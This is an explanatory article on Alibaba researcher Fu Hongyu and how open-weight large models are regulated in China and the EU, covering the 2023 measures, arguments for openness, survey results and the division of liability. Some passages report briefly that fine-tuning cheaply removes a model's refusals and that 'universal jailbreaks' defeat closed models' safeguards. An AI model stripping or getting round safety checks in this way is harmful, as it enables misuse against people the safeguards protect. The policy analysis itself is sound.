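# Fu Hongyu on how open-source large models should be regulated

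## Fu Hongyu's role and what "open source" means for a large model

Fu Hongyu (傅宏宇) is a Chinese AI policy researcher who directs the AI Governance Center of Alibaba Research Institute (AliResearch, 阿里研究院), the policy research arm of the technology company Alibaba. Alibaba also makes Qwen (通义千问), a family of large models, many of which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A large model, or foundation model, is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks.

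Giving a model away in this form creates a problem for regulators, because the company no longer controls what others do with it. People disagree over whether such a company should have lighter duties than one that keeps its model on its own servers, and over who should pay when somebody else's product, built on the free model, does harm. Fu works for a company with a large stake in these questions. Fu also wrote much of the relevant work with others, so anyone who wants Fu's own view has to check first who wrote what.

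### Posts and published work

According to a short biography published by the University of Hong Kong (HKU), Fu directs AliResearch's Data Economy Center as well as the AI Governance Center, and is head researcher of the Alibaba Science and Technology Ethics Committee. He is also an adjunct associate professor of public administration at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance. The reporter Cai (2026) listed the same Alibaba posts in a July 2026 interview for National Business Daily, *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇*, but described the ethics post slightly more narrowly, as head of the committee's research group. Neither account mentions Fu having a role in deciding which Qwen models Alibaba releases.

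HKU credits Fu with reports on generative AI, sustainable development and *AI Security as A Global Public Good*. A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. The journal articles in the biography cover AI transparency, impact assessment, the risks of generative AI and "agile" governance of algorithms, meaning rules that regulators adjust as the technology changes. No title in the list mentions open source.

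The biography also names Fu as a co-author of "China's Artificial Intelligence Law (expert suggestion draft)". Academics have circulated two drafts with similar names. The editors' introduction to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法*, a set of essays on AI legislation, lists an Artificial Intelligence Law subtitled "scholars' suggestion draft" and a Model Law 2.0 subtitled "expert suggestion draft". HKU's subtitle therefore suggests the Model Law, although its main title is closer to that of the scholars' draft. DigiChina has published an English version of the earlier Model Law as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Its title page credits a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and no individuals, so even if Fu did co-write the Model Law, it does not connect Fu with any particular article. Both drafts are proposals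 and have no legal force.

### Who wrote what

Fu is the only named author of a recent essay, *算法影响评估的制度定位、机制模式与改革启示* (Fu, 2026), on the institutional role of algorithmic impact assessment, the practice of examining what an automated system is likely to do to the people it affects. AliResearch published it in April 2026 on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Many AliResearch essays appear only there, behind checks that block search tools and some outside readers, so Fu may well have written more about open source than is available on the open web. HKU lists Fu's journal articles without naming co-authors, so its list doesn't show which ones Fu wrote alone.

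Fu's clearest individual statements on open source are spoken. Fu met reporters in Chengdu on 25 July 2026, during the Digital Week of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Red Star News's *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇* (2026) quotes Fu directly, including the remark that open-source AI gives many small businesses a platform for using AI. Cai's article from the same day reports many of the same points but mostly paraphrases them, and some of its livelier phrases may be the reporter's own. Both articles probably report the same session, so they should not count as separate statements of Fu's position.

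The main co-written text is *Open-Source AI* (2025), by Jia, Zhao, Fu and colleagues. Fu is listed third of its eight drafters. He and one other drafter work at AliResearch, and the other six come from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tsinghua and Beihang universities. Two Shanghai government offices acted as guiding bodies, and the supporting organisations included ModelScope (魔搭社区), the model-sharing platform that Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started in 2022. The group did not mark who drafted which passage, so the report's claims have to be attributed to the group as a whole. The same applies to the study of AI safety as a global public good, which HKU lists as a report by Fu but Jia and colleagues describe as the work of "our team".

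Organisations signed some of the other texts. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）* is a consultation draft on global AI governance from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba Group. *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026) came out under ModelScope's name. These texts are good evidence of what Alibaba and its partners want to argue in public, but they are no evidence of what Fu thinks, even on points where Fu has published nothing and it would be easy to assume that Fu shares the company's position.

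### What a developer opens when it opens a model

Jia and colleagues define open-source AI as a way of producing and applying AI in which developers publish elements of the process, such as software, tools, frameworks, models and datasets, so that users can use or redevelop them. They contrast this with closed source, where a company supplies only the finished product or service. The definition is loose because it does not require developers to publish every element, or any particular one, and sets no licence terms. Under it, a company that releases a model but keeps the training data private still practises open-source AI.

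Programmers have long used "open source" in a stricter sense. In a presentation on the movement's history, the Open Source Initiative (OSI, 2025) set out the four freedoms in the 1986 free software definition: users may run a program as they wish, study and change it, pass on copies, and pass on their modified versions. Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, so the initiative's Open Source Definition makes source code a condition. Someone who has the code can find the line responsible for a fault, rewrite it and test the change.

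A large model has no exact counterpart to that line. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are often billions of numbers. A training process adjusts them step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Nobody writes these numbers, and nobody can read them the way they would read a program. A Chinese law and policy article, *从代码开源到权重开放* ("From Open-Source Code to Open Weights"), describes this as a move from deterministic code to matrices of parameters that represent probabilities. It argues that releasing weights spreads the technology quickly but departs from the open-source tradition in legal character and licence terms, so "open source" is no longer an accurate name for the practice.

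The narrower term "open-weight model" therefore refers to a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published its data and training code. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on four Chinese model families, uses this term for the kind of release that Jia and colleagues call open source. Some licence drafters also treat the weights as what is being released. The OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source body that also supported the 2025 report, wrote the *OpenAtom Model License, Version 1.0*, which defines "model" as the accompanying parameters, with training checkpoints where applicable, and does not include training data.

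Jia and colleagues recognize that the software idea transfers badly. They argue that using, studying, modifying and redistributing a large model takes resources that a single party seldom has, and that a model's complexity and opacity rule out the collective code-writing that built open-source software. They replace the four freedoms with cooperation as the central value. Their point about resources is fair, but resources are not the only obstacle to studying a model. Even a laboratory with all the computers it needs cannot examine training data that the developer has kept private, and cooperation among users will not supply that data.

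A project from Thailand is an example of this in practice. Its representative, Pattarawat Dhanespramoj, told Cai (2026), in *现场直击APEC数字周*, that Thailand lacks the resources to build a foundation model from scratch but needs one that handles Thai language and culture well. The team took existing open models, such as Qwen, trained them further on data from Thai partner institutions, and called the result Thai LLM. They then opened it to the public and to companies so that banks and health-care firms could adapt it for their own use. In regulatory terms, Alibaba, which released Qwen, is the model developer, Thai LLM is a derivative model (one made by altering or further training a released model), and a bank that builds a customer service on Thai LLM is a downstream deployer.

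With a downloaded Qwen model, such a team can inspect the weights and the network's design, run the model offline and test it for as long as it likes. It cannot inspect the full set of text Alibaba trained the model on, because Alibaba has not published it. If the model gets a piece of Thai history wrong, the team can measure the error and train the model to correct it, but it cannot look up which documents caused the error.

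The team can change the model a great deal through further training, which alters the weights themselves. A customer of a closed chatbot cannot do this directly. The same access lets a malicious user train away the model's refusals. The team cannot rebuild the model from scratch with some of the data left out, because that would take the original data and a budget that Cai puts in the tens of millions of dollars for foundation models generally.

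Released weights differ most from a hosted service in that the developer cannot recall them. A company that hosts a chatbot can fix a fault for all its users at once, or shut the chatbot down. If Alibaba found a dangerous fault in a Qwen release, it could take down the download page and publish a repaired version. But the copy in Thailand would keep working, as would Thai LLM and whatever the banks had built from it, until each holder chose to replace its own copy. This also gives the Thai team a reason to want the weights, because Alibaba cannot take away a model the team has come to depend on.

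### What China's 2023 measures cover

China's central regulation on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the measures with six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content, but not to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to that public.

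That exclusion was added after the draft of April 2023. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, compared that draft with the final text and found that the regulator had taken up public comments and expressly excluded research, development and internal use. In their view, this considerably lightened the burden on developers while a model is still being developed, and reassured firms that wanted generative AI only for their own staff.

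Publishing weights does not fit clearly into either half of Article 2. A file of parameters produces no text until somebody runs it, so a developer that only uploads one does not obviously provide a content-generating service. Yet the upload is public and goes well beyond internal research. The article has no clause for this case. On a plain reading, it applies to the common situations as follows.

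| Activity | Position under Article 2 |
|---|---|
| A company trains a model and keeps it in the laboratory | Outside |
| A company gives a model to its own staff only | Outside |
| A developer uploads weights for others to download | No express rule; the upload alone generates no content |
| A developer runs a public chatbot in mainland China on the same weights | Inside |
| Another firm downloads the weights and runs a public chatbot there | Inside, for that firm |

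The same company can appear in several rows. Alibaba does when it publishes a Qwen model and also offers it to the Chinese public as a chatbot, and the question of its duties needs a separate answer for each role.

The 2023 measures were still the basis for the Cyberspace Administration's work in late 2026. Its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), cites them by name and mentions no amendment. The notice describes two procedures for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of generative AI services file with the national office, while applications that directly call an already filed model register with a local office. Applications already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, but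 the notice does not count published weights separately.

Three of the 133 services newly filed in September and October 2026 run on the user's phone. So a company that offers a model to the public as a service is still covered by the filing system even if the model runs on someone else's device. A firm that downloads open weights, retrains them and runs the new model itself is a harder case. It is plainly a provider, but it is unclear from the notice whether its product still "directly calls" the filed model or needs its own filing.

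One court has already applied the measures to a business built on an open model. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2025 against a platform where users generated pictures of the character Ultraman. The platform offered small add-on models that steer an image generator towards a particular subject. The court treated the operator as a generative AI service provider because it served end users directly, had adapted the open model for specific uses and earned money from the output. By Just Security's account, the ruling concerned the platform operator, so it is poor evidence of what obligations the publisher of the underlying weights would have.

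According to Cai's paraphrase of the July 2026 interview, Fu described Chinese practice as "agile governance" that regulates models themselves and extends to the services at the front line of application. The interim measures follow roughly the reverse order. They apply when a service is offered to the public, and they reach the model through that service, for instance by requiring providers to use foundation models from lawful sources.

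## The case for openness: cooperation, innovation and safety

Fu and seven co-drafters set out the fullest argument for openness that carries Fu's name in *Open-Source AI* in July 2025. They were responding to what they call "insular vanguardism", a way of developing AI in which a few companies compete for data and computing power, keep what they learn to themselves, and spend so much that most others drop out. The remaining companies then advance the technology in small, expensive steps. The co-drafters accept that competition has value, but deny that AI advances by competition alone.

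### Three reasons to look beyond competition

Spending the most does not guarantee the best model. Developers compete largely by relying on the "scaling law", the observation that models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Jia and colleagues treat scaling as one of several ways to improve models. Their main example is V3 and R1, two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released around the end of 2024. These models convinced many people that a developer with limited resources could produce a very strong model.

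The bottlenecks also differ. A model that does mathematics may have too few formal mathematical rules to learn from, and more computing power will not supply them. Other gains come from redesigning the network or fitting software and hardware together more closely. The group concludes that rivals no longer have one obvious thing to compete over.

Finally, AI does little for society while it stays in a laboratory. The group wants it to change from a "frontier technology" into a "social technology", one that ordinary industries use and that is developed with social aims in mind. Makers and users of AI would then be harder to tell apart, and competition between clearly separate players would make less sense. Fu's remark in Chengdu about small businesses is close to this last point.

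These reasons are stronger arguments against secrecy than against competition. DeepSeek was itself a competitor. An industry with several bottlenecks can still be fiercely competitive, as car makers show by competing over engines, batteries and design at once. And a closed model can spread through many industries if its owner sells access over the internet. The reasons do support the more modest claim that useful knowledge about AI is scattered across many organisations, and that a company which publishes its model lets more of them contribute.

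It is hard to say how much this has added to innovation. Jia and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted about 1,500 open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2011 and 4.3 million in 2024, but many of these may have few users. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of what open-weight models add to the economy. They inferred a benefit from related fields, including a 2024 estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That estimate is only a rough guide to the effect of open-weight models, because weights differ from source code.

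### Nash, Kant and the decision to share

Jia and colleagues give cooperation three features. First, the parties depend on one another and take that into account when they decide. Second, they share some interests or beliefs, which cooperation can bring out. Third, the group argues, recognising both facts changes how the parties decide, so that their decisions lead to a "Kantian equilibrium" instead of a "Nash equilibrium". The report does not work through an example, so the following numbers are invented. Two firms each decide whether to publish their models, and higher numbers are better.

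| | Firm B publishes | Firm B stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A publishes | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| Firm A stays closed | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. If B publishes, A gets 4 by publishing too, but 5 by staying closed and learning from B's model. If B stays closed, A gets 1 by publishing and 2 by staying closed. A therefore does better by staying closed whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In the equilibrium, both stay closed and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both published.

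In a Kantian equilibrium, each firm instead makes the choice it would want both firms to make. Both publish, since each gets 4 if both publish and 2 if both stay closed. Jia and colleagues explain the idea with the Confucian maxim that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. By that maxim, a firm that hopes to learn from its rivals' models should not hide its own.

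But firms can choose openness without any of this. Suppose that publishing also gives a firm 2 extra points, from outside improvements, recruits, or customers for paid services such as the cloud computing that Alibaba sells. If its rival publishes, the firm now gets 6 points for publishing and 5 for staying closed. If its rival stays closed, the firm gets 3 for publishing and 2 for staying closed. Publishing is better in both cases, so the firm would do it out of self-interest alone.

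Repetition can have the same effect without the extra points. Suppose the two firms face the original table with every new generation of models, and each publishes until the other stops, then stays closed for good. A firm that stops publishing first gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, publishing is at least as good as stopping when 4/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 1/3. A firm that cares even moderately about the future will therefore keep publishing.

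The group's own account of Chinese practice fits self-interest fairly well. They write that training a model is so expensive that the supply of open models depends on the few organisations able to do it. They therefore recommend attracting those organisations with a platform that supports a model from release to use. A firm that reasoned in the Kantian way would need this incentive less. They offer no evidence that any company published a model for Kantian reasons.

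The difference matters because a Kantian firm would keep publishing even if closing its models became more profitable, while a firm that publishes for profit could be expected to stop.

The same theory lies behind the group's claim that cooperation is the aim of open-source AI, whereas in software it was a by-product of programmers' freedom. Jia and colleagues object that the four freedoms are costly to exercise on a large model and, on their own, do too little to drive innovation or spread the technology. If cooperation is the aim, a release can succeed because many people build on the model, even if its training data is secret and it would fail a test based on the freedom to study it.

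### What ModelScope's users said

The group also worked with ModelScope to survey people who take part in open-source AI. It advertised the questionnaire on ModelScope's home page and in the platform's developer groups from 14 to 19 July 2025, and received 1,136 valid responses. As far as the group knows, nobody had surveyed this community in China before.

Many of the survey results support the theory. Asked why they had joined, 70% of respondents chose agreement with the idea that AI should be open, and 43% chose the tools and computing support that make models easier to use. More than 70% saw a benefit from openness in each of five areas: innovation, cost, variety of uses, time to market and number of users. The agreement with openness in principle is the closest thing in the report to evidence of Kantian motives. But joining a community requires very little, and a company deciding whether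 to give away an expensive model may think differently.

Actual returns were more modest. About 15% reported major gains from their investment in open source and 34% reported slight gains, while 20% had seen almost none and expected none for a long time.

Safety came last among the benefits. In the report's text, 61% said openness helps improve safety (the figures in its chart add up to 63%), and only 28% thought it helps a great deal. Unknown safety risks were also the most commonly cited obstacle, at 37%. Another 36% said developers do not open enough, and 23% named problems with legal compliance. The group takes the gap between 37% and 23% as a sign that people worry more about risks they cannot foresee than about breaking clear rules.

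Respondents also gave their reasons for choosing open and closed models:

| Reason | For choosing open | For choosing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 56% | 29% |
| Easier to deploy | 48% | 27% |
| Better control of safety risks | 32% | 43% |
| More technical flexibility | 18% | 8% |
| Higher model quality | 12% | 27% |
| More public trust | 8% | 12% |

Control of safety risks was the most common reason for choosing a closed model. This may be partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, so a respondent could have been thinking of leaked customer data, hacked servers or a model that helps someone build a weapon. Openness affects these risks differently. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep patient records away from an outside supplier, but the same release may still help an attacker elsewhere.

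The sample is a bigger problem because it was not random, so the margin of error of about three percentage points for a random sample of 1,136 people does not apply. The respondents were already on a platform for sharing open models and chose to fill in a questionnaire about them. People who avoid open models, or gave up on them, had little chance of seeing it. The high support for openness is therefore weak evidence about Chinese developers in general. The doubts about safety deserve more weight because they come from people likely to favor open models, but they are still opinions and cannot settle whether openness makes AI safer.

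### Safety as a global public good

A year earlier, in July 2024, Fu and the other authors released *AI Security as A Global Public Good* (*人工智能安全作为全球公共产品*), the report on HKU's list, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) compare it with three other international statements. Jia and Zhao worked on both papers, so the comparison is not fully independent.

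In their 2024 report, Fu and co-authors argue that countries should share the knowledge and ability needed to govern AI. Such knowledge fits the definition of a public good, because if regulators in one country find a good way to test a model, regulators elsewhere can copy it and the first country loses nothing. Fu and co-authors treat safety as one part of governance, alongside reliability and fairness, and rely on governments and other organisations to coordinate and learn from each other's policies. A statement that leading AI scientists agreed in Venice that September focused more narrowly on preventing catastrophes and on technical ways to verify that advanced systems are safe.

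Blomquist and colleagues describe a well-known weakness of public goods. A company that spends money on safety pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to others. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the work to the rest, and together they do too little.

The first payoff table also applies here if "publish" is replaced with "pay for safety work". Publishing a model can bring a firm customers, but safety work that mostly protects strangers may benefit the firm much less. Kantian reasoning would therefore be more useful here than in explaining why firms publish models. A law that made every firm do its share would also be more useful here.

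The public-good argument does not show that developers should release weights, because they can publish their test methods and the faults they find while keeping the model closed. A downloadable model has the two properties of a public good, since it is easy to copy and hard to keep from others, but so does a version with its safeguards removed. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety and capability are often hard to separate, because some safety research also makes models more powerful. They suggest looking for what developers can share without spreading dangerous abilities, such as methods for testing whether a model holds up under attack.

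### Whether open models are safer

The usual safety argument for openness is that more people can look for faults. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister (not to be confused with Fu Hongyu), made this argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she said that open source has risks but helps people find and deal with weaknesses in time, and that the complete opacity of some large companies' models is more worrying. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, speaking at the same session, replied that bad actors could misuse open models, but agreed that openness makes problems easier to spot.

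The two sides agree about finding faults, but faults are harder to repair than to find. A researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous advice has to retrain it and check that the new training has not broken something else. Even then, nobody can recall the old copies, and someone who wants the dangerous advice will keep one.

Training away a model's refusals is also cheap and easy, according to Özcan and colleagues. They cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to a harmless task, and standard tests often missed the change. Licences offer limited protection, since a developer may never learn who broke them. For example, Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

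In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against taking comfort from this because capabilities were rising quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in 2026 the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks related to cyberattacks and biology. The model was only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test.

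Openness doesn't explain all of that difference. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more before releasing it, and the result doesn't show how Qwen would behave. Safeguards on closed models also fail. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in models from xAI and Google, though both companies can still repair their models.

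Supporters of open models reply that the people who protect computer systems need good tools too. Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during what The Next Web calls "OpenAI's breach". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, much faster than a hospital can. Open weights did help a defender in Delangue's example, but Hugging Face has expert engineers that most hospitals lack.

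The French company Mistral has released a small open model that checks text and images against rules the user sets. This can help a bank keep its chatbot's output within the bank's rules, but an attacker running a model at home will leave the check out.

Jia and colleagues call the effect of openness on AI risk disputed, and do not claim that openness is enough to make AI safe. They list checks that the Chinese open-source community has developed, including reviews of model content and third-party safety tests. Such checks do the most good before release, when a platform can still refuse a dangerous model. They also matter more for some models than for others. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a small model that sorts customer emails is of very little use to an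 attacker. Testing before release matters far more for a model that can help with a serious cyberattack, because the developer cannot undo the release.

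## Lighter duties for open release and the division of liability

People who want gentler rules for open models often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that a developer who publishes weights should have fewer duties before release, such as testing the model, documenting it or filing it with a regulator. The second is that the developer should pay less of the compensation if somebody is later harmed. Lawmakers can accept either claim without the other. They could require almost nothing before release and make the developer pay for every injury, or they could require many tests and then bar lawsuits against any developer who passes them.

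The claims affect each other where liability depends on fault. If a court has to decide whether the developer broke a legal duty, removing the duty usually removes the liability too, even without a separate rule about compensation.

### Control, foresight, profit and repair

The first argument for fewer duties is that developers who publish a model's weights cannot control copies on other people's machines. A company that runs a chatbot can watch for misuse, block accounts and answer complaints, but the developer can do none of this for those copies, so a duty to monitor users would be impossible to fulfil. The developer also cannot foresee whether a downloader will use the model to sort emails or to advise patients. The developer earns nothing from the download itself, so a university laboratory might stop publishing models if each release needed a compliance department.

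These points are much weaker for what happens before release, when the developer alone chooses the training data, decides which dangers to test for and decides whether to publish. The downstream deployer later connects the model to data and tools and decides whether a person must approve its actions. *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, argues that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choices.

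On this principle, open developers should have lighter duties to supervise users, or none. Their testing duties should be at least as heavy as those for a closed model, because testing after release is too late.

Who can repair the fault also matters for compensation. A bank that builds a product on an open model controls the product and earns money from it, but perhaps only the developer can find out what went wrong in the original training. Liability is easy to divide when one party has the control, the foresight, the profit and the ability to repair, but these are often split between parties.

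Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, rejects any open-source exemption and wants developers and deployers to be liable for harm from the intended uses of their systems and from foreseeable misuse. That would give developers a strong reason to be careful, but almost any misuse of a general model is foreseeable in some form.

### What Fu has written on duties and liability

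The title of Fu's essay on algorithmic impact assessment mentions neither open models nor liability, but the method is relevant to both. A bank that scores loan applications with a model can identify the people it affects and estimate how often it will wrongly refuse them. A developer who uploads a general model cannot do this, because nobody has yet chosen a use for it. The deployer is therefore better placed to assess a particular use, with the developer supplying test results. This is an inference from the method, not a position Fu has taken on record.

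In the July 2026 interview, Fu did not say how to divide duties between a model's developer and the companies that build services on it. In the statements on the open web that are attributed to Fu individually, Fu endorses neither an open-source exemption nor a rule on who should be liable.

The group that included Fu said more in *Open-Source AI*, which ends with five proposals for "responsible open-source AI":

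1. Study and promote open source, and build public agreement about its value.
2. Reform the governance of open-source AI in line with how the technology and the industry develop.
3. Make safety part of the open-source spirit, and prepare for the particular problems of releasing frontier models.
4. Extend open source beyond programmers, by training people who know both AI and another field.
5. Create institutions that reward cooperation.

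Under the second proposal, the group writes that open source is important but should not grow without order. They call for reform because they are still unsure whether open-source AI can sustain itself and whether people can control its risks. The third proposal relies heavily on self-governance and on dealing with problems as people use the technology, and includes a call to help those less able to manage safety.

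The proposals are compatible with lighter duties for most open models and strict tests for the most capable ones. The group proposes no threshold or exemption and does not divide liability between developer and deployer. More than 60% of the ModelScope users it surveyed agreed that open-source AI would face growing compliance pressure.

Alibaba staff have taken a clearer position on early regulation. In the 2024 Tsinghua-Alibaba consultation draft, Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming of Alibaba and two Tsinghua co-authors warned that regulators might mistake possible risks for present ones and discourage industry with premature rules. Fu did not co-write the draft.

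Alibaba also wrote a report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state standards body. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they argued in April 2025 that licences for open-source AI may need stricter limits on use than software licences, depending on the model's abilities and risks. Such a licence places duties on the person who downloads the model without changing the developer's own duties.

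### Which draft law Fu helped write

The "expert suggestion draft" in Fu's University of Hong Kong biography (2025) is almost certainly the Model Law. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Model Law's title has always included the words for an expert draft. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led its drafting group. The rival scholars' draft of March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), lists seven drafters, and Fu is not among them.

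It is less certain which version Fu worked on. Version 2.0 is the most likely, because MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, though that company may not be Alibaba.

The Model Law's treatment of open source changed between versions. In DigiChina's translation, version 1.0 provides for state support of open-source platforms and communities but has no open-source exemption. Developers of foundation models would have to manage risks, help other firms meet their duties and set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. A developer that breached a legal duty would have to compensate the people harmed unless it could prove it was not at fault.

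Version 2.0, from April 2024, appears to have added a provision under which those who gave AI away as open source could face less liability, or none, if they disclosed its functions and risks or could show a compliance system that met national standards.

According to AI Safety in China, Version 3.0, from March 2025, defines open-source AI and would let developers train open-source models on copyrighted online material unless its creators opt out. It also protects companies from some copyright claims under certain conditions. High-risk applications would still need a licence.

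### The scholars' draft and the EU AI Act

Zhang and colleagues treated open release more generously. Under Article 90 of their draft, a company that builds on a foundation model is liable for the harm its product does. The foundation model's provider shares that liability if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that the company was breaking the law. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this shared liability.

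Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. Zhang and colleagues class the largest foundation models as "critical AI", whose developers must assess risks every year and prepare for emergencies. But Article 95 makes no exception for these models, so a company could escape these duties for its most powerful model by releasing it as free and open-source. Victims would have to rely on China's general law on torts and defective products.

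Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk (as some hospital systems are), fall under one of the act's bans, or are subject to its transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds the exemption very limited in practice and notes that later amendments moved the deadlines for most of the act to 2027 and 2028.

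Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models who publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence need not write technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on their models. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

Models with "systemic risk" do not qualify for this relief. The act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though a developer can contest the presumption. Developers of these models must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, whether or not they publish the weights. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but the threshold stops a company from avoiding every safety test by publishing its largest model.

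The AI Act sets duties but leaves compensation mostly to other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The exemption would probably cover a university's research model, but it might not cover a model that a company publishes to attract cloud customers.

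### Four cases

The following cases show how far it is possible to separate the developer's responsibility from everyone else's.

| Case | Who controls the use? | Who could foresee the harm? | Who earns money? | Who can repair the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital adapts a model and a patient is harmed | Hospital | Mainly the hospital | Hospital | Hospital, in its own system |
| A fraudster strips the safeguards | Fraudster | Fraudster; developer only in general terms | Fraudster | Nobody, in that copy |
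| A fault in the base weights spreads to derivative models | Each deployer | Developer, with good testing | Deployers, and perhaps the developer | Developer, in new versions |
| The developer sells the open model as a cloud service | Customer and developer | Both | Both | Developer |

Suppose a hospital downloads a general model, trains it on patient records and uses it to suggest drug doses. The model suggests ten times the right dose, a doctor accepts it and the overdose injures the patient. The hospital chose the task and the records, and decided how carefully doctors should check the answers. If the developer never offered the model for this purpose, the hospital should compensate the patient, because it made those choices and can most easily prevent the next mistake.

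Zhang and colleagues' draft would lead to much the same result. It allows doctors to use AI decisions only as a reference, and it would require providers of systems that significantly affect people's lives to prove they were not at fault. The Hangzhou court's Ultraman ruling, reported by Just Security, also suggests that the hospital would be liable, because it adapted the model for its own service. But that was a copyright case about pictures, so it is only a rough guide to liability for medical injuries.

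The answer changes if the model already had the fault when the hospital downloaded it. For example, the developer may have seen in its own tests that the model confused two drugs with similar names, but left this out of the documentation. The hospital should have run tests too, but the developer withheld information that would have helped it find the fault. The patient cannot be expected to work out which round of training caused the fault, so it would be fairer to let the patient claim from the hospital and let the hospital recover a share from the developer.

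A fraudster downloads a model, trains away its refusals and uses it to write thousands of scam messages to pensioners. This costs little, and the developer can foresee that somebody will do it, but not who. The fraudster should compensate the victims, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A rule that punishes developers for ignoring known misuse does not help the pensioners, because the developer cannot stop a copy running on the fraudster's own computer.

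Harris would hold the developer liable if the misuse was foreseeable. This seems too harsh for ordinary fraud. The criminal could have used another model or written the messages by hand, so it is hard to show that the release caused the loss. A bank also has a better chance than the developer of stopping the payments.

The case for holding the developer responsible is stronger if its model gives someone real help with a biological weapon. But liability also works badly here because a company worth 10 billion yuan cannot pay for 1,000 billion yuan of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it consider only 1% of the possible loss. A duty to test models before release, with the power to block it, does more good than a promise of compensation.

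Suppose a model tends to write code with a particular security hole, and 2,000 companies build products on the model. The developer could find the fault with a test that costs 1 million yuan. Each deployer could find it for 50,000 yuan but expects to lose only 10,000 yuan from it on average, so no deployer has a financial reason to look for it, although together they expect to lose 20 million yuan.

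If the developer is exempt from liability, it has little reason to spend the 1 million either, apart from protecting its reputation. These numbers are invented, but real models spread further than this one. Cheung and Wang report that Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivative models on Hugging Face. Leaving all the liability with deployers works worst in this case, because the developer can prevent the harm for far less than they can.

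Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, a provider that discovers a problem tells the developer, who must investigate at once. If the problem arose during development, the developer must warn all other providers and suspend the product until the problem is fixed. This procedure works well for a hosted model with known customers.

An open developer may not know who has downloaded the weights and cannot suspend their copies. It can still publish a warning and a repaired version, and sharing platforms can alert the makers of derivative models they list. A deployer who ignores a clear warning should bear more of the liability for later harm.

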